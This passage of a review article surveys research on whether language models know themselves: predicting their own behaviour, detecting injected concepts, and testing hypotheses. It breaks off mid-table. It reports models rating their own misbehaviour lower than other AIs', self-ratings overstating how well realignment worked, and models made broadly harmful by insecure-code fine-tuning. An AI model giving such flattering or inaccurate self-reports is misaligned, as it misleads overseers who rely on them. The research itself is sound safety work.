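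This suggests a simple explanation in which the model never observes its own behaviour. The vector makes risk more prominent in everything the model does, including when it chooses a lottery and when it answers in one word whether it prefers risk or safety. Similarly, a drug that made gambling attractive would make people gamble more and also say, truthfully, that they liked gambling, without their needing to track how often they bet.

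The ability is also narrow. Vectors for risky choices produced self-aware answers about insecure code only 18% to 22% of the time, and vectors for insecure code produced self-aware answers about risk only 10% to 11% of the time. Fine-tuning therefore does not seem to activate a general ability in models to describe themselves.

A model's self-description and behaviour do not always have the same cause. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that one set of directions in a model's activity changes what it says about its attitude to risk, and a different set changes the risks it takes. Making a model describe itself as cautious may therefore not make it act cautiously. The paper also found that instructions meant to make models take more risks worked largely through cues specific to the task, such as choosing larger quantities.

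Models' accurate reports about themselves are harder to explain by a single familiar concept when the preferences are invented. According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different features, and the models could report these weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from general knowledge or from the question. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have stored facts about themselves in training rather than observed their decisions as they made them.

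### Models that call themselves harmful

Self-descriptions would be especially useful if they revealed that training had made a model dangerous. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models more harmful in general. They then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' responses were and had the models rate themselves, both on scales from 0 to 1.

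| Data | Stage | Measured harmfulness | Self-rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | after wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Trivia | after correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Code | after insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Code | after secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 versions of the models, the rank correlation between self-ratings and measured harmfulness was 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that asking models about themselves can give useful information about their safety. However, after the corrective training, the trivia models' self-ratings fell by 77% while their measured harmfulness fell by only 39%, so anyone relying on the self-ratings would have overestimated how well the training worked. The gap came mainly from the two smaller sizes.

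The two columns are not directly comparable, because the measured figures count only the worst of ten responses to each prompt, but the difference in how far the columns fell is still informative. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls this kind of untrained self-awareness unreliable and trains an adapter that makes models report what they have learned.

### Nine kinds of question

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, built a benchmark that scores models' answers about themselves against what they actually do, whatever route they use. It has nine tasks:

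| Question to the model | Form of answer | Highest possible skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will this change to the prompt alter your answer? | yes or no | 0.5 |
| How likely is this change to alter your answer? | number | 0.25 |
| How likely are you to answer this correctly? | number | 0.25 |
| How confident were you in your answer? | number | 0.25 |
| How likely is a certain feature to appear in your output? | number | 0.25 |
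| Which of three changes is most likely to alter your answer? | choice | 0.67 |
| Which part of the prompt affects your output most? | choice | 0.67 |
| What will your full output be? | text | 1 |
| What edit to the prompt would alter your answer? | text | 1 |

The raw scores run from 0 to 1, but they can be misleading. Suppose changes to the prompt alter a model's answer only 5% of the time. By always saying "no change", the model gets 0.95 without knowing anything about which changes matter. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a predictor that knows only the base rates. For a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question, it always gives the most common answer, and for a number it always gives the average. The result is the skill score:

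skill = model's score − base-rate predictor's score

The model that always says "no change" has a skill of 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. Another model, whose answers change half the time, might score 0.75 at predicting when they change. The base-rate predictor would score 0.5, so this model's skill is 0.25. Its raw score is lower than the first model's, but only its predictions contain information about particular cases.

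The last column of the table follows from this definition. On a yes-or-no question, the base-rate predictor is right at least half the time, so skill can be at most 0.5. On tasks with numerical answers, the score is 1 minus the squared error, and always answering with the average earns at least 0.75, so skill can be at most 0.25. A perfect model would therefore average no more than about 0.54 over the nine tasks, although Zeng and colleagues describe the ceiling as 1. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 0.147, which is still poor, but less so than it would be if the ceiling were 1.

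The limit also makes models hard to compare. If changes alter a model's answer 5% of the time, its skill on the yes-or-no task can't exceed 0.05, even if it predicts every change. Zeng and colleagues found that some smaller models had more skill on this task than several stronger ones. If the stronger models' answers were harder to alter, that could explain part of the difference. Dividing each model's skill by its highest possible value would largely solve this problem.

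In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that adding a short misleading statement to a maths problem would not change their answers. The statement changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten.

In another, the prompt asked Claude Opus 4.7 how many hours two people need for a jigsaw puzzle and told it to give a number smaller than the correct one. It ignored this instruction in all five attempts and answered one hour, so removing the instruction changed nothing. Removing the request for hours changed every answer, usually to 60 minutes. Yet Opus 4.7 predicted that the instruction to give a smaller number would be the most influential part of the prompt.

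### Training models to predict themselves

Zeng and colleagues made training data by having another model suggest changes to prompts from about 100 public datasets. They ran the target model with and without each change and used the outcome as the correct answer for reinforcement learning. Training on a mixture of tasks raised the average skill of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and also worked for smaller and larger versions of Qwen3. Training on one task often helped with others, but unevenly. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not transfer reliably to other tasks.

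They also trained the models on longer conversations, in which a model had to predict how an earlier change would affect a judge's rating of its later behaviour. This training improved Llama's and GPT-OSS's skill on the original benchmark but reduced Qwen's.

These gains do not always depend on a model's privileged access to itself. Zeng and colleagues trained models to estimate how likely a change was to alter an answer, and Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Self-prediction did have an advantage when they compared Qwen with GPT-OSS. General ability seems to matter at least as much as whether a model is predicting itself.

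### A theory of AI assistants

Blandfort and Pawar's study has the strongest controls for general knowledge. They tested six smaller models once each, and Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, for 12 entries in all. Nine evaluations covered behaviours such as lying under pressure, discrimination and cheating for a higher score, and each had several conditions. In the test of giving in to users, for example, each condition was an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often the model abandoned correct answers in that subject. The model then predicted its rate for each condition.

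They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. As a control, they asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also checked how well the other models' answers about themselves predicted the target model's measured rates.

| Information given to the model | Answers about itself | Answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
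| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. The 0.35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels out some of their individual errors, so it is less surprising than it looks. In a fairer comparison, between single models' answers and single models' behaviour, the correlation was only slightly higher with the answering model's own behaviour (0.27) than with other models' behaviour (0.25).

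A poor result would mean little if all the models behaved alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliably measured variation was specific to each model, using 1 − (r/c)². Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. With r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, for example, the share is 56%. The estimated share was often large, up to about 97% for agents' compliance with an airline's rules, but it was only about 4% for accuracy in different academic subjects, where models find the same subjects hard.

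Giving models a record of their own past behaviour raised the correlation to 0.19, but a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same record. The useful information was in the record, and the models had no visible advantage in interpreting records of their own behaviour.

The results do not rule out a little self-knowledge. Predictions based on the exact questions still had a partial correlation of 0.12 with the model's behaviour after the researchers accounted for how other models behaved. This correlation came mainly from two behaviours, discrimination and giving in to users, and could reflect careful reading of the questions rather than self-knowledge. The three frontier models' self-reports were not significantly better than those of the smaller models, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

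The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description put their own rate 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. With the exact questions, the gap was 9 points. On academic accuracy, where a high rate is good, they put their own rate higher. A developer who wants to know how often a model will misbehave may therefore do better to ask it about AI agents in general.

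Fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour improved its predictions for the kind of question in the training data, but also changed that behaviour. For example, if a model gives in to users 40% of the time, and learning to report this lowers the rate to 25%, its answer of 40% will be out of date. This was less of a problem for Zeng and colleagues, whose results did not change significantly when they updated the correct answers during training to match the model's current behaviour. Their adapters may have altered the models' behaviour less.

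### Why Introspect-Bench gives a different answer

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, conclude that frontier models do have privileged access to their own behaviour. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 examples of four tasks:

- Predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, in one's own response to a prompt.
- Predict which option one would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning it through.
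- Given one's own response, pick which of five versions of a question produced it.
- Write ten clues to a secret word so that a fresh copy of the same model can guess it.

The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so they could not simply produce the response and read off the result. On average, a model did better on tasks about its own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021). Llama 3.3 70B was best at predicting words, with 60%, and Grok 4.1 Fast was best at identifying the question, with 61%.

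Differences between the tasks partly explain the conflict with *Strangers to Themselves*. Naphade and colleagues mostly ask about one response to one prompt, which the model can begin to work out internally without writing anything. How often a model gives in to users is a fact about many conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run of the network represents such a rate, because it exists only in how the connection strengths respond to each case. If so, a model could be good at predicting its next few words but be unable to look up its general habits.

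An experiment by Naphade and colleagues supports this explanation. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly assigned words. The model then became better at predicting its first word, although it had never been asked to do so in training. A learned link from the prompt to the word is enough to produce this result, so the model does not need a description of itself.

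Self-knowledge may also be unnecessary to explain the results on ethical dilemmas. When GPT-5.2 was asked to predict what it would choose after reasoning, its answers were closer to those later choices than when it was asked to choose at once. Naphade and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model has access to its long-term behaviour. But they also found that asking Qwen3-32B for a prediction spread its attention more widely over the prompt, and they suggest that this leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. Such analysis would bring the answer closer to the reasoned choice even without self-knowledge.

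The controls matter at least as much. Unlike the outsiders in Binder and colleagues' test, those in Introspect-Bench had no training on the target's past responses. The researchers also chose tasks on which models give different answers, so an outsider that answers from its own habits will usually be wrong, like the model whose favourite noun was "stone". The secret-word game has a similar problem, since a fresh copy shares all the associations of the model that wrote the clues. All the models also scored above 90% on the game, so it is too easy to show differences between them.

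Introspect-Bench is therefore fair evidence that a model's own computations help it predict its immediate output, but weak evidence that a model can predict how it generally tends to behave. Blandfort and Pawar's negative result on that second question is more convincing, because even with access to every test question, their models did no worse when asked about AI agents in general instead of "you".

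## Whether models can report their internal states

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the sum, while another works out its last digit. If the first path narrowed the answer to between 88 and 97, for example, and the second gave a 5, only 95 would fit. But when the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

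Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it. Its explanation was therefore probably general knowledge about addition. Any outsider could have supplied that, whereas introspection means reporting one's own internal states through access that an outsider lacks.

Checking a model's report by tracing its computation is slow. It took a few hours of human work even for prompts of a few dozen words. A quicker approach is to put a known state into the network and see whether the model reports it.

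### Injecting a concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic developed this approach, called concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record the activity of one layer just before it answers. Do the same with many other words, and subtract their average from the activity for bread. The resulting list of numbers represents the concept.
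2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
3. While the model processes this question and answers it, add a multiple of the list to the activity of the same layer.
4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, reports an injection, names the right concept, and reports the injection before mentioning the concept.

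The order matters in the last step because adding the numbers for bread makes a model more likely to talk about bread. A model that had already mentioned bread could infer the injection from its own words.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. None of the released Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, which suggests a false-alarm rate below about 3%. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. The model also succeeded about as often (18%) when invited to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, so it was probably not reporting injections just to be able to mention the word.

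In many of the failures, the injection influenced the model without the model reporting it. For example, one answer after "ocean" was injected was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections made the model talk about the injected concept uncontrollably or produce garbled text.

In a second experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the reply, it more often said that it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason. The model therefore seems to check its reply against its earlier internal activity, not just against the text.

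This effect was strongest when the injection was slightly over halfway through the network, whereas the first experiment worked best about two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey takes this difference as a sign of several separate mechanisms and cautions that each may be shallow and narrow. The models also described how the injected thoughts felt, but these descriptions may be entirely made up.

### Detecting an injection without knowing what it is

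Nobody outside Anthropic can change Claude's internal activity, so later studies have used models whose weights are public. Small models need a different test. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) found that an injection makes Llama-3.1-8B more likely to say "yes" to any question. The effect on questions about injections was almost perfectly correlated with the effect on factual questions whose answer is no (r = 0.999).

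In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the original test with 821 concepts on two much larger models. The table gives the range across injection layers, as a share of coherent answers.

| Model | Reports an injection | Also names the right concept | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
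| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The models often noticed an injection but named the wrong concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, one would expect near misses, such as "river" for "ocean".

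Lederman and Mahowald ran two further experiments to separate detecting an injected concept from naming it. In the first, they made the concept word appear earlier in the conversation. At the layers where this helped most, Qwen's rates of correct naming and detection rose by 17.7 and 11.4 percentage points, respectively. In the second, they stopped the injection just before the model began to answer, and correct naming fell sharply. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, but name the right concept mainly because the injection pushes them to talk about it.

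Some of the detection is also doubtful. At many layers, an injection made Qwen just as likely to say that a different model had received one as to say that it had. Even at one of the better settings, it answered yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than that, so a real effect remains, but only at some layers.

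Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found more sensitivity to content. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only during the first exchange of a conversation and removed it before asking about it, so any effect had to come from the stored activity of that exchange. When the model chose from nine concepts under the best prompt, it gave "programming" a probability of 99.9% after an injection of programming and "death" 89% after an injection of death. It never identified cats or bread when those were injected. Lederman and Mahowald object that such tests do not clearly distinguish recognising a concept from being more likely to mention it. The objection still applies after the injection has ended, because traces of the injection in the stored activity could favour one item on the list.

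The results also depended heavily on the prompt. With the basic prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. After the model read a document about how such introspection might work, these probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. The same document reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

Two other results suggest that the Qwen model was responding to something fairly general. It did about as well when the prompt wrongly described the intervention as fine-tuning. Injections also changed its answers to factual questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under some prompts, they changed these answers more than they changed its answers about injections.

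### How the detection works

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. Certain patterns of activity in the model's later layers, called gates, promote the answer "no" by default. Injections activate patterns in earlier layers, and these suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different early patterns, but they act on a common set of gates.

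This is more than a simple bias towards "yes". For pairs of easily detected concepts, Macar and colleagues injected the difference between the two, first in one direction and then in the opposite direction. In 23.3% of pairs, both injections triggered detection, which could not happen if detection depended only on how far an injection pushed the activity in one particular direction.

The yes-or-no ability seems to come from training after pretraining. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B has published versions from each stage of training. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Fine-tuning on the better responses alone did not produce it.

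Some of the later training also hides the ability. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activity associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Developers train many models to deny having thoughts, which may be why the models often answer "no" despite an internal signal. A low detection rate can therefore understate what a model has available to report.

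Asking a model where a concept was injected avoids the bias towards answering "yes". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) injected a concept at one of ten marked words and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". A random guess among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Names the right position | Says "none" when there is no injection |
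| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

The first column is somewhat flattering, because the researchers had kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in earlier trials.

Zou and colleagues found that the model relies mostly on two groups of attention heads to report an injection and its position. Attention heads are components that draw information from selected earlier positions in the text. One group influences whether the model reports an injection, and the other helps select the position. When the researchers combined the first group's activity from an injection at one word with the second group's activity from an injection at another, the model usually named the word used for the second group.

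But this task may require very little access to the network's internals. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected patterns into one of nine sentences and compared OLMo 3 32B's answers with those of a linear probe that read the activity at the position just before the model's answer.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
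| Before any training | 37.2% | not reported |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing gives 11.1%. A probe could do better even in an untrained network, because the ordinary flow of information between positions carries traces of the injection forward. The signal was already very easy to read by the end of pretraining, so the model only had to learn to report it. This is much simpler than working out how several paths combined to produce 95. The base model's score also dropped to 37.7% when the injection was at the seventh layer instead of the first.

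### Two conditions for introspection

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh and colleagues argue that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. First, answering correctly must require privileged access to the model's internal states, not just the input. Second, it must require second-order computation, in which the network represents something about its own representations, such as that one of them is abnormal, and not only the subject it is processing.

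Privileged access is not enough for introspection, because everything a language model does depends on its internal activity. A model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative uses that activity, but nobody calls this introspection. Similarly, a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size might reliably detect injections without monitoring the model's internal states in any richer sense.

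Some experiments do not meet even the first condition. In one type, researchers calculate a label for each sentence from the model's own activity, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new sentences. Good performance need not involve introspection, even though the labels come from inside the network. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers did as well as the models or better using only the words' initial embeddings, before the network had processed them. When they changed the labels so that they no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the most common label.

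They found the same in a test of conflicting information. Suppose a model has learned that the capital of France is Paris, but the prompt gives evidence that it is Rome. Researchers measured from the model's activity how strongly it favoured each answer, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. The classifier saw only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome" from the prompt.

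| Model | Answer whose strength is predicted | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | Paris (learned) | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | Rome (in the prompt) | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Paris (learned) | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Rome (in the prompt) | 42% | 50% |

The classifiers may have used how common the names are, since models' answers about well-known things tend to be harder to change. These results show that the models could have done this well without introspection, but they do not prove that the models lack it.

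Concept injection meets the first condition because it leaves the text unchanged. But "someone altered my activity" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. To separate the two claims, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both done well on the original test, often reported these misleading prompts as injections.

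That result is hard to interpret because a model that detected something odd had no accurate answer available. A version with three possible answers (an injection, a manipulated prompt or neither) is more convincing. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen tended to answer "neither". Gemma 3 27B also failed. So these models detect irregularity, but there is no good evidence that they can identify what kind it is. This is consistent with the finding that the Qwen model did equally well when its prompt described the wrong intervention.

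Passing the three-answer test would not meet the second condition either, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. A network could learn to recognise the typical signature of an injection without representing its own states as its own. They suggest looking for an internal signal that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that the network uses, for example to decide when to express doubt.

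### Reporting randomly assigned preferences

Models never encounter injections in normal use. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to ordinary decision-making. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, such as which flat Macbeth would choose. For each character, they randomly assigned a weight between −100 and 100 to each of five attributes. The training examples showed only the resulting choices.

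In an invented example with two attributes, each measured from 0 to 1, Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area. A flat with values of 0.9 and 0.2 scores 80 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.2 = 64. Another with 0.3 and 0.8 scores −8, so Macbeth chooses the first flat.

After training, the researchers used each model's choices between new options to estimate the weight it gave each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The table gives the correlation between the reported and estimated weights.

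| Stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After practice at reporting weights for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Practice also improved the models' reports about characters for whom they had learned no weights, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. This is weaker evidence than the results with random weights, because anyone can roughly guess what a given character would want in a breakfast cereal.

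A model could have stored the fact that Macbeth likes high ceilings and repeat it without examining how it decides. Plunkett and colleagues accept this explanation as possible, and it is quite plausible here because the question is about a character.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for evidence on this inside Qwen3-32B. They saved versions of the model at different points in the same kind of training:

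| Training step | Correlation between choices and assigned weights | Correlation between reports and choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could report how it was choosing. In the later version, the preferences were stored five or six layers earlier in the network. The order of layers may matter here, as it did for Tom Barrow's birthplace, because the layers that put preferences into words can only use information from earlier layers. Consistent with this, a 14-billion-parameter model could not report its weights accurately after ordinary training, but did much better when the researchers trained only its first 10 to 20 layers.

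Atkinson and colleagues then measured how much each fine-tuned component contributed to choosing and how much to reporting, and compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, their similarity averaged 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not, although all of them chose well.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the stored-fact explanation, in which the model uses one record to make choices and a separate one to describe them. Accurate reports apparently draw on some of the same information that produces the choices. But a single stored fact about Macbeth could produce both the choices and the reports, and the model would still be recalling that fact rather than observing itself as it decides. The study therefore supports a causal link between the reports and the decisions but does not show second-order computation.

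### Useful reports without the strong definition

In reply to Singh and colleagues, Zou and colleagues argue that anomaly detection can be a form of introspection rather than an alternative to it. They count a report as introspective if it is accurate, depends causally on the internal state by a route that does not pass through the model's own output, and is not merely a direct translation of that state into words. Singh and colleagues agree that the researchers they criticise define introspection by what it does, and object mainly to the stronger reading that a term like "introspective awareness" invites.

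The weaker standard is often enough for practical purposes. A car's oil-pressure light is useful even though nothing in the car represents the engine as an engine. Models can also learn narrow self-monitoring very well. According to Singh and colleagues, Rivera and Africa (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect changes to its activity, and it detected 95.5% of them with no false alarms.

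But a report that meets the weaker standard is informative only about the state it describes. A model that can locate an injection may still wrongly say that it adds by the schoolbook method. Anyone who wants to rely on a model's explanation of its reasoning needs evidence that explanations of that kind are accurate.

A model may be able to report only some of its internal activity. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small collection of patterns in Claude, each linked to a word. Claude can report these patterns when asked what it is thinking about and can change them on request, but it is less able to report its other representations. If the paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59 lie mostly outside this collection, that would explain why it could not describe them.

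There is much less evidence about the newest models, because most of the follow-up work used open models from 2024 and 2025. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (December 2026) repeated the main injection experiments on a wide range of models and called the overall results "fairly messy". Explanations that do not involve introspection could account for much of the apparent success. Shiller accepts that the strongest closed models might be different, but only the companies that own them can run the test, and he argues that it is up to their researchers to show a difference.

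## Whether AI systems test their own assumptions

A system can discover that one of its beliefs is wrong without understanding its own workings, as long as it looks for evidence that could contradict the belief. People often fail to look for such evidence. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told volunteers that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule they had to find. They could propose other sets of three numbers and learn whether each one fitted, then state the rule once they felt confident.

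The rule was "any increasing sequence of three numbers". Volunteers tended to start with a narrower guess, such as "even numbers increasing by two", and to propose sets that fit it.

| Proposed numbers | Do they fit "even numbers increasing by two"? | Do they fit the true rule? | Effect on the hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8, 10, 12 | yes | yes | none |
| 20, 22, 24 | yes | yes | none |
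| 6, 4, 2 | no | no | none |
| 1, 2, 3 | no | yes | refutes it |

Every set that fits the narrow hypothesis also fits the true rule, so someone who proposes only such sets will always get a yes. Only a set that the hypothesis excludes and the rule allows, such as 1, 2, 3, can reveal the mistake.

A test is positive if the hypothesis predicts a yes and negative if it predicts a no. Positive tests can be useful, as the psychologists Klayman and Ha showed in 1987. Suppose the rule and the hypothesis change places, so that the true rule is "even numbers increasing by two" and the hypothesis is "any increasing sequence". The positive test 1, 2, 3 gets a no and refutes the hypothesis, which no negative test could do. Since people rarely know in advance whether a hypothesis is too narrow or too broad, they need both kinds of test.

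### A word game with hidden categories

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) turns Wason's task into a word game for language models. The player sees three items, such as a bat, a bird called a skimmer and a small primate, and has to find the hidden category. Here the category is "animals", but all three items are vertebrates, so the player is likely to start with a category that is too narrow. If it guesses "vertebrates", proposing three insects would show that the category is wider, while proposing three fish would not help because fish fit both categories.

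On each turn, the player either states a hypothesis and proposes three items to test it, or guesses the answer. A second copy of the same model has the answer and responds. The player has 20 turns.

Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat won the most, 75%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68%. Both are reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning at length before answering. The best non-reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. But two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, won only 12% and 21%, less than any non-reasoning model.

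The models that used more positive tests won fewer games, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning training. Bertolazzi and colleagues also analysed the 1,200 games individually and found that when the share of positive tests was ten percentage points higher, the odds of winning were about a third lower, which would reduce an even chance to about 40%. Wrong answers from the second copy made no clear difference.

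This doesn't show that negative testing is generally better, because the researchers designed the games so that players would start with hypotheses that were too narrow. Refuting a hypothesis also isn't enough, because the player needs a good idea to replace it. GPT-OSS-20B refuted its current hypothesis with 59% of its tests, more than any other model, but GPT-5.2-Chat won more games while refuting its hypothesis with only 50%.

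In lost games, players often turned to superficial hypotheses, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat did this at least once in 92% of its losses. However, lost games run to the full 20 turns, which leaves more time for such hypotheses, so some of them may be a result of being stuck rather than the cause.

### Ignored evidence in scientific tasks

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied how models handle evidence in scientific work, which is less tidy than a game with a fixed answer. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents and watching for colour changes.

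The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Stronger models have since replaced all three. The researchers sampled the agents' written records, or traces, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, evidence or a change of belief. They then looked for patterns in how the steps were connected.

| Pattern | Share of traces |
| --- | --- |
| The agent gathers evidence but does not use it | 68% |
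| The agent states a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| The agent revises a belief after evidence refutes it | 26% |
| The agent tests one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

The 26% is a share of all traces, not of all refutations, so the total includes traces where the agent's first idea was correct and it had nothing to revise. The 68% also includes tasks with little to find out. Agents ignored evidence most often, in 82% of traces, on tasks with known procedures, where the best agents came close to perfect scores. For example, an agent can reasonably move on without comment after a program reports that it has converted a file.

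The share was 60% on the tasks that depended on hypotheses, which is the more worrying figure. Agents also left a hypothesis untested in 63% of these traces. Even the best combination of model and software succeeded less than 60% of the time on the hardest versions of the ion task and of a task on identifying molecules.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled all the models' traces, including its own, which could have introduced bias. In a check on 25 traces, its labels agreed with people's 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with each other. A more serious limitation is that the labels depend on what the agents wrote. A model may take a result into account without mentioning it, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method of addition it had not used. Anthropic acknowledges the same limitation in its own studies of models' written reasoning.

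### Worlds with unfamiliar physics

A model can often solve a textbook problem by recalling the relevant law, which makes it hard to see whether it can discover one. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing models in 22 simulated worlds with unusual laws of motion. In one, the force between particles regularly switches between attraction and repulsion. In another, invisible particles pull on the visible ones. The models chose their own experiments, whereas the transformer in the orbit experiment received a fixed set of data.

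Each attempt goes as follows:

1. The model places particles in the world, chooses their starting speeds, and says when it wants to measure them.
2. A simulator returns their positions and velocities, with some random noise added to the positions.
3. The model studies the results and plans another experiment. It can also propose a law and have a program find the numbers that make it fit best.
4. After at most 16 rounds, the model submits an explanation in words and a program that predicts how particles will move.

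The predictions and the explanation get separate scores. The prediction error is the average squared distance between the predicted and true positions of new particles, divided by the variance of the true positions. Always guessing the average position would give an error of about 1. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the explanation from 0 to 1 using a marking scheme written by people. To pass a world, a model needs an error below 0.1 and an explanation score of at least 0.9 in the same attempt.

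Wiemann and colleagues tested 11 models, giving each one five attempts at every world. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Explanation score | Prediction error | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed in five attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
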